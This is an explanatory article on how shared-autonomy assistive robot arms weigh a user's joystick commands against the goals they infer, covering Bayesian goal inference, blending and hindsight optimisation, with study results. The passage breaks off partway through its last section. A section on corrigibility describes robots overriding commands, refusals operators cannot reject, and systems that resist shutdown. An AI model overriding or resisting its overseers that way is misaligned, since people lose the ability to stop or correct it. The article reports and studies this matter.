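# How assistive robots defer to their users' goals

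## What does it mean for an assistive robot to defer to its user?

An assistive robot helps a person, often one with a motor impairment, carry out everyday physical tasks such as eating, dressing or fetching things. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on these robots and found that the work clustered around getting about, feeding and housework. Many designs use shared autonomy, in which the user's input and the robot's own plan together determine what the robot does. Users seldom control every joint themselves or leave the robot to work alone.

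Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, and "shared autonomy" to space robotics about twenty years later. Researchers have since tried to distinguish the two terms, but Hagenow and colleagues use them interchangeably. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that they classified, 49 concerned assistive robots, more than any other application.

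An assistive robot and its user can disagree about a motion they both control. The robot defers when something that comes from the user settles the disagreement. This may be her current command, the goal behind it, or her authority to stop or redirect the robot. These usually agree. When they conflict, a robot that defers to one overrides another, so a claim that a robot defers to its user is incomplete unless it specifies which of these the robot defers to.

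Suppose a woman with limited arm movement uses a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, which *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) presents as a way to manage everyday tasks without a caregiver. A mug and a bottle stand on the table in front of her, a hand's width apart, with the mug on the left. She wants the mug, and she steers the arm with a two-axis joystick. A camera gives the robot the position of both objects, but the robot can infer which one she wants only from how she moves the joystick.

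### Why the command is an imperfect guide

A robot hand has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: three directions of travel and three of rotation. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. The joystick that controls them has only two, so designers usually add control modes, each of which connects the joystick to a different few movements. *LAMS* (Tao, Yang et al., 2025) describes an arm on which pushing the joystick up can move the gripper forward, move it up, tilt it up, or open it, depending on the mode.

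To fetch the mug, the woman has to travel towards it, switch modes, turn the gripper, switch again and close it, often with more switches in between. Each switch takes time, interrupts the movement and makes her recall which mode she needs. *In Time and Space* (2023) reviews work by Herlant and colleagues, who found that tasks took markedly longer when users started the switches themselves than when switches came at the time-optimal moment. But fewer switches do not guarantee a faster task. In an earlier virtual-reality trial by the *In Time and Space* team, adaptive mappings reduced the number of switches but did not change completion time.

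Even within a mode, the same joystick input can rotate the arm differently once the gripper has turned by 90 degrees, as *Point and Go* (2025) illustrates for the standard scheme. People who cannot use a hand joystick have even more limited controls. The operator in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) drives four-legged robots with arms by moving a mouthpiece with the lips. The designers had to fit control of each robot's nine degrees of freedom, its gripper and the switching between robots into seven input channels and the two axes of the stick.

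The robot may also receive an input that the user did not intend. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the physical action that a user intends from the action that the interface measures. Motor impairment, stress or faulty equipment can make the two differ. Their main test case is the sip-and-puff device, a straw through which hard and soft sips and puffs stand for two mode switches and two directions of motion. Fatigue or saliva in the straw can turn one signal into another. In a pilot test, they also gave a joystick and a head-operated array the same sparse mapping that sip-and-puff uses. Performance on both fell, and the differences between the three devices largely disappeared, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the mapping and would remain even for a user with a steady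 hand.

If a user pushes the joystick to the right while the robot's arm hovers between a mug and a bottle, the robot measures the same signal whatever her reason. She may want the bottle after all, or she may be steering around the mug to reach its handle. Her hand may have slipped, or she may have forgotten that the joystick is in rotation mode.

### The command, the goal and the authority to overrule

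A robot that defers to the command executes the push, so the arm goes to the bottle even if the woman's hand slipped. This lets her learn what each push does, and the robot never substitutes a guess of its own. The system that Gopinath and colleagues built stays close to this kind of deference, but it follows the command as the user meant to give it. It blocks or replaces a signal only when it is fairly certain that the user intended a different action from the one it measured.

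A robot that defers to its user's goal treats each push as evidence of what she wants. If half a dozen earlier pushes led towards the mug, one push to the right barely changes the robot's estimate of her goal, and the arm carries on to the mug. This protects her from slips, but a deliberate push can also have almost no effect. When the estimate is wrong, the arm may move towards the bottle while she pushes the other way.

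Her authority to overrule the robot differs from both because it does not depend on her having a good reason or on the robot knowing that reason. Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that she wants the mug, and she presses stop as the gripper is closing on the handle. She may have seen steam, or she may want to do the last part herself. A robot that defers to her authority stops, even though she still wants the mug and deferring only to her goal would give it grounds to finish the grasp.

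For a robot that executes every input literally, pressing stop is just another command, and the robot will obey it. Once the robot is allowed to depart from the user's commands, her authority to overrule it matters separately, because it determines which inputs the robot may not depart from. This authority can even conflict with literal execution. Suppose the gripper's open fingers are around the bottle, and she pulls the stick back to move the arm away. In gripper mode, on the mapping that Tao and colleagues use, that signal closes the fingers. A robot that follows the command literally then grips the bottle she was trying to leave, and her attempt to redirect it fails.

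People have preferences about how a task gets done as well as about its result. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls the object the goal and each way of grasping it a target. A ball in one of its illustrations has 16 targets, and the method assists towards whichever is easiest to reach. This is probably harmless for a ball, but the woman may care that the arm takes the mug by its handle and does not swing across the bottle. *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024) treats assistance as value alignment, which means matching what the robot does to what the person values, and points out that people can have an almost endless range of preferences about chores such as setting a table. It seems best to count these preferences as part of the goal, so if the woman wants the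 mug upright and held by the handle, a robot that brings it by the rim has only partly met her goal.

Users also have smaller goals that serve larger ones, which makes it easy to claim that a robot defers when it defers little. The claim is meaningful only if it specifies which level of goal the robot defers to. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a user who is clearing a table and steers the robot towards a bottle with an unstable grasp that will fail. If the robot's model rates the user as adaptable, the robot moves towards the option it scores as optimal instead, because it predicts that the user will switch. Otherwise, it goes along with the user to keep their trust. A robot that moves towards its own option defers to the user's goal of clearing the table but overrides the goal of grasping this bottle in this way, perhaps for an excellent reason.

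### Obedience, compliance and corrigibility

Robotics papers seldom define deference. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) define it explicitly in a human factors engineering paper, *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, which makes "defer to people" one of fourteen rules for designers. The rule requires that users can take full control, that the automation follows their directions, and that its output does not unduly sway their judgement. The authors argue that automation should defer because people are responsible for the outcome even while the automation is in control. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to override it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

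That rule covers the user's commands and authority to overrule the robot, but not the goals the robot infers. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, also put the human in charge. Their user leads by setting objectives, monitoring the system and overriding it when it goes wrong, typically without giving continuous low-level commands. On this view, an arm may depart from the woman's joystick input while she remains its leader. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that automated responses must not override human commands, and designers who say "human-centred" could mean either. Javdani and colleagues cite evidence that users often prefer more control than an autonomous takeover leaves them.

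Obedience is a narrower idea: deference to the user's command. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the probability that the robot follows the human's order, and contrasts the literal order with the preferences underlying it. This measure counts any match between the order and the robot's action, whatever caused it. A robot that ignores the woman and heads for the mug based on its own estimate therefore scores as obedient whenever she happens to order the same move.

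A robot arm is compliant in the mechanical sense if it gives way when somebody pushes it, and Hagenow and colleagues count 24 papers that use compliance control. Compliance can also mean doing as one is told. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) sorts refusals by their justification (evidence that refusal is necessary, a legal or ethical norm, or efficiency) and by how far the user should be able to reject them. In some of its cases, the operator cannot reject the refusal. A related idea, intelligent disobedience, appears in work on guide robots, where *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes agents that defer to the user's goal by overriding an immediate command after considering the plan it serves.

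Corrigibility, a term from AI safety, is an AI system's openness to being corrected or shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the original 2015 account by Soares and colleagues, on which a corrigible agent does four things:

- it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break;
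- it preserves their ability to correct or shut it down as the system evolves.

Thorstad also describes Thornley's narrower shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes corrigibility more loosely, as remaining amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, specifies that requests for these changes come through designated channels, which for the robot arm might be a stop button or a spoken word.

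Corrigibility is the technical concept closest to deference to the user's authority to overrule, and it requires more than stopping on request. An arm that stopped whenever the woman pressed the button, but moved the button out of her reach, would obey each press without being corrigible. An arm can adjust every third push of her joystick and still be corrigible, provided that she can stop and redirect it. The off-switch game is a simple model of whether a robot that pursues a person's goals has any incentive to let that person turn it off. The term "corrigible" doesn't fit the wheelchair arm exactly, because Soares and colleagues had in mind programmers, who can rewrite the system, whereas the woman can stop and steer the arm but probably cannot change its software.

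### The noisily rational user

To defer to a user's goal, a robot needs a way to infer that goal from the user's pushes. The algorithms that do this share a few terms. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each possible action. A cost is a number that measures how bad a step is, such as the time it takes, and a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. The value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it now and acting well afterwards. A belief over goals, or goal belief, assigns a probability to each goal the user may have, such as 50% for the mug and 50% for the bottle.

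A model of the user ties these together. A perfectly rational user would always choose the action of highest value, and then a single slip to the right would prove to the robot that the woman wanted the bottle. The noisily rational user chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues write this as

P(action) ∝ exp(value / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets the amount of noise. As β shrinks towards zero the user becomes perfectly rational. As it grows without limit, she picks at random.

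Suppose the woman wants the mug, and pushing left has a value of 2 while pushing right has a value of 0. With β = 1, the two weights are exp(2), about 7.4, and exp(0), which is 1, so she pushes left with probability 7.4/8.4, or 88%, and right with probability 12%. Her chance of pushing left drops to 73% at β = 2 and rises to 98% at β = 0.5.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the user's goal from the observed push. For each goal, it multiplies the probability of that push under the goal by the probability the goal already had, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the values are mirrored for the bottle and the belief starts at 50–50, one push to the left raises the mug's probability to 88% and a second raises it to 98%. A slip to the right then brings it back to 88%.

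The robot's starting belief can matter as much as the user's push. If she has reached for the bottle nine times out of ten in the past, the robot starts with a 10% probability that she wants the mug, and one push to the left raises it only to 45%. A robot that acted on the most likely goal would still move right, toward the bottle, while she pushed left. A second push raises the probability to 86%, and the robot would then move left too.

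Javdani and colleagues use a version of this model in which the probability of an input falls exponentially with its extra cost, and their robot can update and respond 50 times a second. Their version assumes that the user's goal stays fixed and that she chooses her inputs without regard to the robot's help. A real user can break either assumption. She may change her goal, or she may stop pushing once she has learned that the arm will finish the reach.

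*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* points out that the usual methods need to know in advance either the user's possible goals or the reward behind them. If the woman wants a napkin, which isn't on the robot's list of goals, the probabilities for the mug and the bottle still add up to one, so the robot can only count her pushes towards the napkin as evidence for one or the other.

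The formula's treatment of noise is also questionable. In the formula, a mistake becomes rarer the worse its consequences are. Slips at the interface need not follow that pattern, since a soft puff can register as a hard one however much is at stake. So Gopinath and colleagues measured these slips directly. They showed each participant a command such as "Soft Puff" on a screen, recorded what the device registered, and used the results to estimate how often each of that person's intended signals registered as another.

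Few systems have that kind of data from the people they are meant for. Half of the 87 papers that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed involved no participants with disabilities, and *Point and Go* reports a user study with 11 participants, all non-disabled. A β that fits non-disabled users could easily be too low for her. If the robot assumes β = 1 and the true value is 2, then after two pushes to the left it assigns the mug a probability of 98% when the evidence supports only 88%.

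## How does a robot choose between the command and the goal behind it?

A shared-autonomy arm repeats a short loop many times a second. It reads the joystick, updates its belief about the user's goal, chooses a motion, and moves. The arm can treat the user's command both as evidence about her goal and as a motion to execute directly. Control methods differ mostly in how much the command still directly shapes the arm's motion once the belief about her goal has shifted.

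### Updating the goal belief

Suppose the woman with the wheelchair arm starts with the gripper well back from the table. The mug and the bottle are then in almost the same direction, so each push is weaker evidence than in the earlier example. A push leans left with probability 0.6 if she wants the mug and 0.4 if she wants the bottle. The robot initially assigns each goal a probability of 0.5, and she makes three pushes that lean left.

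| Pushes so far | Weight for the mug | Weight for the bottle | Belief in the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.500 × 0.6 = 0.300 | 0.500 × 0.4 = 0.200 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.300 × 0.6 = 0.180 | 0.200 × 0.4 = 0.080 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.180 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 0.080 × 0.4 = 0.032 | 77% |

Each push multiplies the odds on the mug by 1.5. The robot's belief that the user wants the mug passes 80% on the fourth push and 90% on the sixth. The designer decides what counts as one push. A loop that runs 50 times a second takes fifty readings during each second of a steady push, so each reading has to multiply the odds by far less than 1.5. Otherwise, a brief push on the stick would make the robot nearly certain.

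The robot also has to separate the user's motion from its own. Many predictors use only the arm's starting and current positions, which works if the user alone moved it. Once the robot helps, the arm drifts towards whichever goal already had the higher probability, and the predictor then counts that drift as new evidence for the goal. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief from the joystick inputs alone.

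How much of the past the robot uses matters too. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, compared two predictors on recordings of people steering a robot arm. One picks the object nearest to the current input. The other takes account of the path so far and works out how much of a detour it would be for each goal:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

detour = cost of the path so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

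If her path is no worse than the best path to the mug and one unit worse than the best path to the bottle, the weights are 1 and 0.37, and equal priors give the mug 73%. In the recordings, this second predictor picked the right object for significantly more of the time. The set-up favoured it because the target was always the farther of two objects, but it still did better after Dragan and Srinivasa allowed for that. But if the bottle stands directly behind the mug, the best path to the bottle runs past the mug, so a perfect approach to the mug supports both equally, and a small wobble shifts the estimate towards the bottle.

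### Blending the command with the robot's plan

With a likely goal in hand, the simplest thing to do is average. Dragan and Srinivasa called this policy blending, and took it up again in a journal article in 2013:

executed motion = α × robot's motion + (1 − α) × user's command

Suppose the robot plans to move left towards the mug at 4 cm per second while the woman pushes right at the same speed. The arm moves in her direction only if α, the arbitration weight, is below 0.5. With α at 0.25 it moves right at 2 cm per second, with α at 0.75 it moves left at 2 cm per second, and at 0.5 it stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that she can get out of such a standstill by changing her input, except in contrived cases, such as a robot that opposes every possible input with exactly the matching weight.

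Many earlier methods fit the same formula. In a system where the robot takes over when the gripper comes close to an object, α jumps from 0 to 1, and in one where a force field nudges the arm away from obstacles, α is constant.

The robot defers to the user's command when α is 0 and to the goal it has inferred when α is 1. At 1, the user's push has no direct effect on the motion, even if the robot has inferred the wrong goal. At values in between, the command and the inferred goal each supply part of the motion.

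Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction. (A designer can also leave the choice to the user, who sets α with a dial in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025).) In their experiment, confidence came from distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 40 cm, an arm 30 cm from the mug has a confidence of 0.25, and one 10 cm away has 0.75. This is a stand-in for the goal belief, and the two can come apart. An arm that passes close to the bottle on its way to the mug would score high confidence in the bottle if the predictor picks the nearest object. The probability of the predicted goal is an alternative measure, which Dragan and Srinivasa also mention.

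Eight students tested two versions of the rule. A camera tracked each student's body and turned the posture into a command for the robot's arm. Two objects stood on a table, and the student had to use the arm to grasp the farther one. Under timid assistance, the robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. Under aggressive assistance, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. In half the tasks, the experimenters told the robot the correct goal. In the other half, it headed for the nearest object until the student's input came closer to the correct one. Tasks were also either easy or hard, and the hard ones put the target at the limit of what the student could reach through the interface. Each student used both kinds of assistance on all four resulting types of task.

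The average task took about 28 seconds. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, a wrong prediction cost 30.1 seconds, and aggressive assistance was 19.4 seconds slower than timid assistance overall. That last difference came from the tasks on which the robot was wrong:

| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | About the same | Timid faster |
| Hard task | Aggressive faster, for every student | Timid faster |

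The interaction between aggressiveness and correctness was statistically significant, but the three-way interaction with task difficulty was not (p = 0.11), so the evidence that aggressive help is useful mainly on hard tasks is thin, though the idea is plausible.

Students tended to prefer whichever assistance was faster, with a correlation of 0.66. On easy tasks where the robot predicted the goal correctly, opinions split, and some students chose timid assistance although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without noticing that they were no longer controlling it. People also steered less precisely while the aggressive robot was doing the work. This made their goals harder to predict, so a robot that helps more may have worse evidence about whether its help is right.

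The overall average is a poor guide to choosing a setting because the experiment made the robot wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance would be faster if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. In the mug example, if the robot's probabilities are accurate, its best guess is wrong 23% of the time after three pushes, just over 16% after four, and 12% after five. Based on that estimate, the arm should stay timid until the fifth push. But the 16% figure comes from eight students and one pair of settings, so it is better treated as an illustration of the trade-off than as a threshold to build into a wheelchair arm.

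### Helping before the goal is clear

This kind of blend requires the robot to choose one goal to plan for. Javdani and colleagues call the approach "predict-then-act" and object that the robot often can't predict the goal confidently until the user has nearly finished. For example, three bites of food on one plate lie in almost the same direction until the fork is above them, so the robot can't easily tell which one the user wants.

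Their alternative considers every possible goal. It treats the user's actual goal as a hidden part of the situation and looks for the motion with the lowest expected cost-to-go, the total cost still to come before the user has what she wants. The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe choices that depend on something the chooser cannot see. Solving a POMDP exactly is infeasible for continuous arm motions, because the best motion now depends on everything the robot might learn later.

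So they approximate, with a method called hindsight optimisation. The robot computes its costs as though it will learn the goal at the very next step. Under that assumption it can work out the cost-to-go separately for each goal, as if it knew that goal, and average the results:

choose the motion a that minimises Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

The sum runs over the goals g, and b(g) is the robot's belief that g is the user's goal. Q_g is the cost-to-go if the true goal is g, the arm is at position x, and the user gives command u, assuming the robot makes motion a now and the best motions afterwards.

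Suppose the cost is the remaining distance, and the mug and the bottle are 40 cm ahead of the gripper, 5 cm to either side of its path. Each is then 40.3 cm away. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings both to 30.4 cm, so the average cost falls by 9.9 whatever the robot believes about the user's goal, and it can help even at 50–50. For the same reason, it can help turn the gripper if both objects call for the same grip. If the gripper is instead exactly between the two objects, 5 cm from each, a 3 cm move to the left leaves the mug 2 cm away and the bottle 8 cm away. At 50–50 the average is still 5, so the robot gains nothing by moving. At 77% for the mug the average drops to 3.4, so it moves left.

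A known drawback of the approximation is that the robot never moves just to prompt a response that would reveal the user's goal, because it plans as if it will learn the goal in a moment anyway. Javdani and colleagues accept this for joystick control, since the user supplies information as she steers, and earlier work suggests that people dislike a machine that keeps querying them.

Their method has no α. The arm adds the robot's velocity to the user's, so her command is never scaled down, but an equal and opposite robot motion can cancel it. The robot defers to her goal by weighting each goal she might have by its probability. While it estimates that the goals are equally likely, it carries out whatever they have in common and leaves the choice between them to her.

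### How hindsight optimisation fared with users

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with distance-based blending in two studies. In the first, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, using two joysticks that together controlled movement in three dimensions. With hindsight optimisation, they finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt more in control with blending. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), their average rating was 2.9. This preference for blending was not statistically significant in so small a group, but it was contrary to what the researchers expected. One participant acknowledged that hindsight optimisation was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

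The recordings suggest why people disagreed. Some who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to steer it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot even when its estimate of the object was right, which suggests it was approaching the object in a way they would not have chosen. For them, the robot deferred to the goal only in the sense of identifying the right object, and missed how they wanted to reach it.

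The second study was closer to the woman's situation. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three control modes to line up a fork, held by a commercially available assistive arm, above one of three bites of food. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself.

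Blending assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. By then the user had usually done the hardest part, turning the fork to point down. Blending was no better than direct teleoperation on success, time or mode switches. Hindsight optimisation had a higher success rate than both, though the difference from blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498), and it was clearly faster than either. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes while using hindsight optimisation.

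Preferences again showed a less clear pattern than task times. Participants ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006), whereas those in the first study had leaned the other way. The difficulty of the task probably explains the change. Participants felt less in control with each increase in autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest of the four methods, but on average they ranked it below direct teleoperation, although the difference was not significant. One participant noted that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

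These results are somewhat stronger evidence against blending as Javdani and colleagues implemented it than against blending in general. Their version calculated its confidence with the distance formula, so it could not help while the fork was far from the plate, however clearly the user had steered. A blend that used the goal belief might have started sooner. But even with a better confidence measure, it would still have had to pick one bite before it could help turn the fork.

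Hindsight optimisation had a fault of its own in the feeding task. When the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, the arm kept returning the fork to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. This could stop the user from reaching the bite even though the robot had inferred the goal. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of struggle and reducing the assistance.

### What a weighted average can get wrong

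Blending can fail when a glass of water stands between the gripper and the mug. The woman steers to pass 10 cm to the left of the glass, and the robot plans to pass 10 cm to the right. Both routes are safe, but with α at 0.5 the arm goes straight through the glass. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, made the general objection that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. This happens because linear blending considers only one intended trajectory for the user and one for the robot. If the robot instead kept several possible routes for both of them, it could look for a pair that agree and are safe. Here it would find that going left suits its own purposes nearly as well.

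*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) reports proofs that this broader method is optimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator, and that linear blending is not. But the method is optimal only relative to the robot's model of the user and the scene, so a robot with a poor model can still knock over a glass. The proofs also don't show how often blending fails. Javdani and colleagues, who also argue that blending can fail, list several earlier studies in which it worked well.

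Hindsight optimisation evaluates the user's and the robot's motions together, so it can avoid the glass if its cost function includes collisions. In the two studies, the cost function depended only on the distance to the target, and Javdani and colleagues mention collision avoidance as a possible improvement.

Another remedy is to combine the operator's command with the robot's assistance first, then check the resulting motion for collisions. da Silva, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Assistance*, did this for an arm on a four-legged industrial robot. The operator states the goal by typing a description of the target, such as "wheel valve", and steers by moving an arm in front of a camera. Within 40 cm of the target, the system bends the commanded path towards it but still gives the operator's command more weight. A separate controller then keeps the arm clear of obstacles,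 even if this means overriding both the command and the assistance. When the operator deliberately commanded a path 6 cm into an obstacle, the arm stayed at least 18 cm away. The full system succeeded in every trial of a valve task and a pick-and-place task, but some trials failed when either the assistance or the collision check was removed.

Using a single α for every direction of movement also works badly with a joystick that has modes. While the woman is in a travel mode, her command for rotation is always zero. If the robot applies the formula to all six degrees of freedom, it treats that zero as what she wants. With α at 0.5, it turns the gripper at half the speed it planned, although she has given no instruction about turning. The robot may also be sure that the gripper should be level but unsure which object she wants, and a single α can't represent both levels of confidence.

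Designers have long split control by dimension in simple ways. Dragan and Srinivasa cite a system in which the robot controlled the angle of a cylinder while the user inserted it into a socket. *BlenDAgger* (2026) computes a separate weight for each group of controls. The person's share of control in a group grows when her input there is large, when it differs from what the robot predicted, or when the robot's policy is uncertain. The system smooths these changes so that she can react to them. In effect, the robot defers to the command in the dimensions where she is steering and follows its own policy in the others. *BlenDAgger* was built for people who correct a robot in order to train it, using a device that controls all six degrees of freedom at once. The woman has two axes, so the robot would receive her input on only a few dimensions at a time. It would need some way to tell whether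 she gave no input on a dimension because she wanted it left alone or because she couldn't reach that control at the moment.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

So far the robot has had a list of possible goals. At a kitchen table it has no ready-made list, so since about 2025 researchers have used pretrained vision and language models to supply one.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), the robot finds possible goals with a camera on its wrist. An off-the-shelf object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm divides the depth image into that many clumps, and the centre of each clump becomes a candidate goal. The robot needs no training on the task or the objects. It scores each candidate by how well the user's push points towards it (30% of the score) and how near it is (70%), then blends the user's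 command with its own, with α rising to at most 0.8. The score depends only on the current push and position, not on a Bayesian belief built up from earlier ones.

Eighteen people compared this vision system with direct teleoperation and with a version of shared autonomy that received its goals in advance. When they moved two objects onto stands, the vision system was faster than teleoperation and came within about 10% of the version given its goals. In the second task, the target was behind two other objects and missing from the advance list. The version with the list steered people towards the wrong objects, and nobody preferred it. Participants rated their frustration with it at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the vision system and 1.6 for teleoperation. In the third task, stocking a shelf while another person moved the bottles around, the vision system was not significantly faster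 than the other assisted version, although participants rated it as more helpful. Three of the eighteen preferred teleoperation on every task. The experimenters simplified the problem by telling both assisted versions where objects could be put down.

Belsare and colleagues capped α, the robot's share of control, at 0.8 so that the user always keeps some control, though only a little. If she pushes against the robot at equal speed, the arm still moves the robot's way at 60% of that speed, and she gets her way only once her resistance has lowered the robot's confidence. When its confidence is high, then, the robot follows the goal it has inferred over the user's command.

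Once the robot has recognised the object, it must still work out what to do with it. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) assists the user with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot motions. The model was not retrained for the task. The user says what she wants, and the network drives the arm towards it. These networks often fail at the moment of contact, so when a detector finds that a grasp or release is imminent, the system gives the user control of the gripper. She can also step in at any other time by moving the joystick.

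While she steers, the system uses Bayes' rule to combine her command with the network's range of likely motions. It treats the command as a noisy measurement of the motion she intends, and the range as the prior belief. If the likely motions formed a single bell-shaped cluster, the result would be an ordinary blend, with α set by the two uncertainties. But when there are two clusters, such as one route on each side of the glass, a push to the left selects the left-hand route, whereas a blend would pull the arm towards the middle. On a drawer task, this method produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending.

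In the main study, 17 able-bodied novices rearranged objects to match a picture, with a limit of seven minutes:

| | Share of sub-tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, with spoken instructions | 13.7% | Always ran out of time |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 seconds |
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 seconds |

The assistance reduced effort but made people neither faster nor more successful than the joystick did. Participants gave input for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds, and reported less mental and physical demand, but they trusted the system less than the joystick. Song and colleagues also found that people who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with the assistance (r = 0.76). Some of that correlation is expected by chance, because anyone who happened to have a bad joystick run would seem to improve afterwards.

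Assistron defers to the stated goal while the arm travels and gives the command much more weight at the point of contact. Even there, the network filters the command for plausibility. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the user's corrections resemble motions the network could have produced. If the woman holds a mug in an unusual way because of her grip or her chair, her corrections may fit that assumption worst.

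A network that completes 14% of its sub-tasks shouldn't have much authority even when the goal is certain. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) therefore multiplies the robot's confidence in the goal by its confidence that it can carry the task out:

robot's weight = σ(κ × (goal confidence × capability confidence − τ) − disagreement)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, κ and τ set its steepness and midpoint, and disagreement runs from 0, when the user and the robot move the same way, to 1, when they move in opposite directions. With κ = 10 and τ = 0.5, if both confidences are 0.9, the robot's weight is 0.96 when the user agrees with it and 0.89 when she pushes the opposite way. If capability confidence falls to 0.5, the weight drops to 0.38 even when she agrees. Whatever values the designer picks, full disagreement can lower the weight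 by no more than about 0.25 through the disagreement term, although her pushes might also change the robot's confidence in the goal. The rule reduces the robot's weight when it is less confident in its own skill, but the robot still defers to the inferred goal far more than to the command.

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, gave the command more priority. Their method is a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses, weights them by the evidence and replaces the set as things change. The guesses come from a large language model that reads a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven. The robot keeps sampling proposals until goals proposed only once make up 5% or less of the total. It discards those goals and gives each remaining one a starting weight based on how often the model proposed it. Common goals therefore start with an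 advantage, and a rare one may not appear at all. The robot then updates the weights using Bayes' rule, based on how well the joystick input lines up with the motion each goal would require. If the input points away from all the goals, the robot stops assisting.

The system defers first to the user's command and uses the goal to take a little of the work off her. α is 0 until one goal passes 80%, which would happen on the fourth push in the mug example, and then rises only to 0.1. Even then, if she and the robot push in opposite directions at equal speed, the arm moves in her direction at 80% of that speed. Only the user opens and closes the gripper.

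Twelve people used the particle filter and three alternatives. With the filter, they succeeded about as often and as quickly as with direct teleoperation but spent less time on the joystick, and 11 of the 12 preferred it. On unfamiliar tasks, it reached 100% success by the third attempt, compared with roughly 67% for SAPS, which blends the user's input with a vision-language-action model. But participants repeated those tasks only with the particle filter, so some of that gain may come from practice.

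Participants complained that one alternative, CASPER, which infers a goal and then carries out the whole skill by itself, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". They told another alternative, SAPS, their goal aloud, but said it still "often resisted their inputs", and eight of the 12 ranked it last. The four systems differ in too many ways to attribute the results to the low α alone, but the reaction to SAPS suggests that users may not accept being overridden even when the robot is right about their goal.

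## Can a user redirect a robot that has inferred the wrong goal?

A robot that defers to an inferred goal can work against its user if it inferred the wrong goal from the start or if the user changed her mind halfway. The joystick has no signal for "wrong object", so she can only push the other way, and the robot weighs those pushes against all the evidence it has already collected.

### Why old pushes outweigh new ones

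Suppose each push favours the goal it points to by 0.8 to 0.2, which multiplies the odds on that goal by 4. If the woman with the wheelchair arm makes ten pushes towards the bottle and then decides that she wants the mug, the odds on the bottle are already about a million to one. Each push towards the mug divides those odds by 4, so she needs ten pushes to bring them back to even and an eleventh before the robot considers the mug more likely. If she had made fifty pushes towards the bottle, she would need fifty-one towards the mug.

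Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, explain this lag by treating the robot and its assistance as a single machine that the user operates. The machine's internal state is the logarithm of each goal's probability. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so apart from rescaling, the update is

new log-belief = old log-belief + evidence from the latest input

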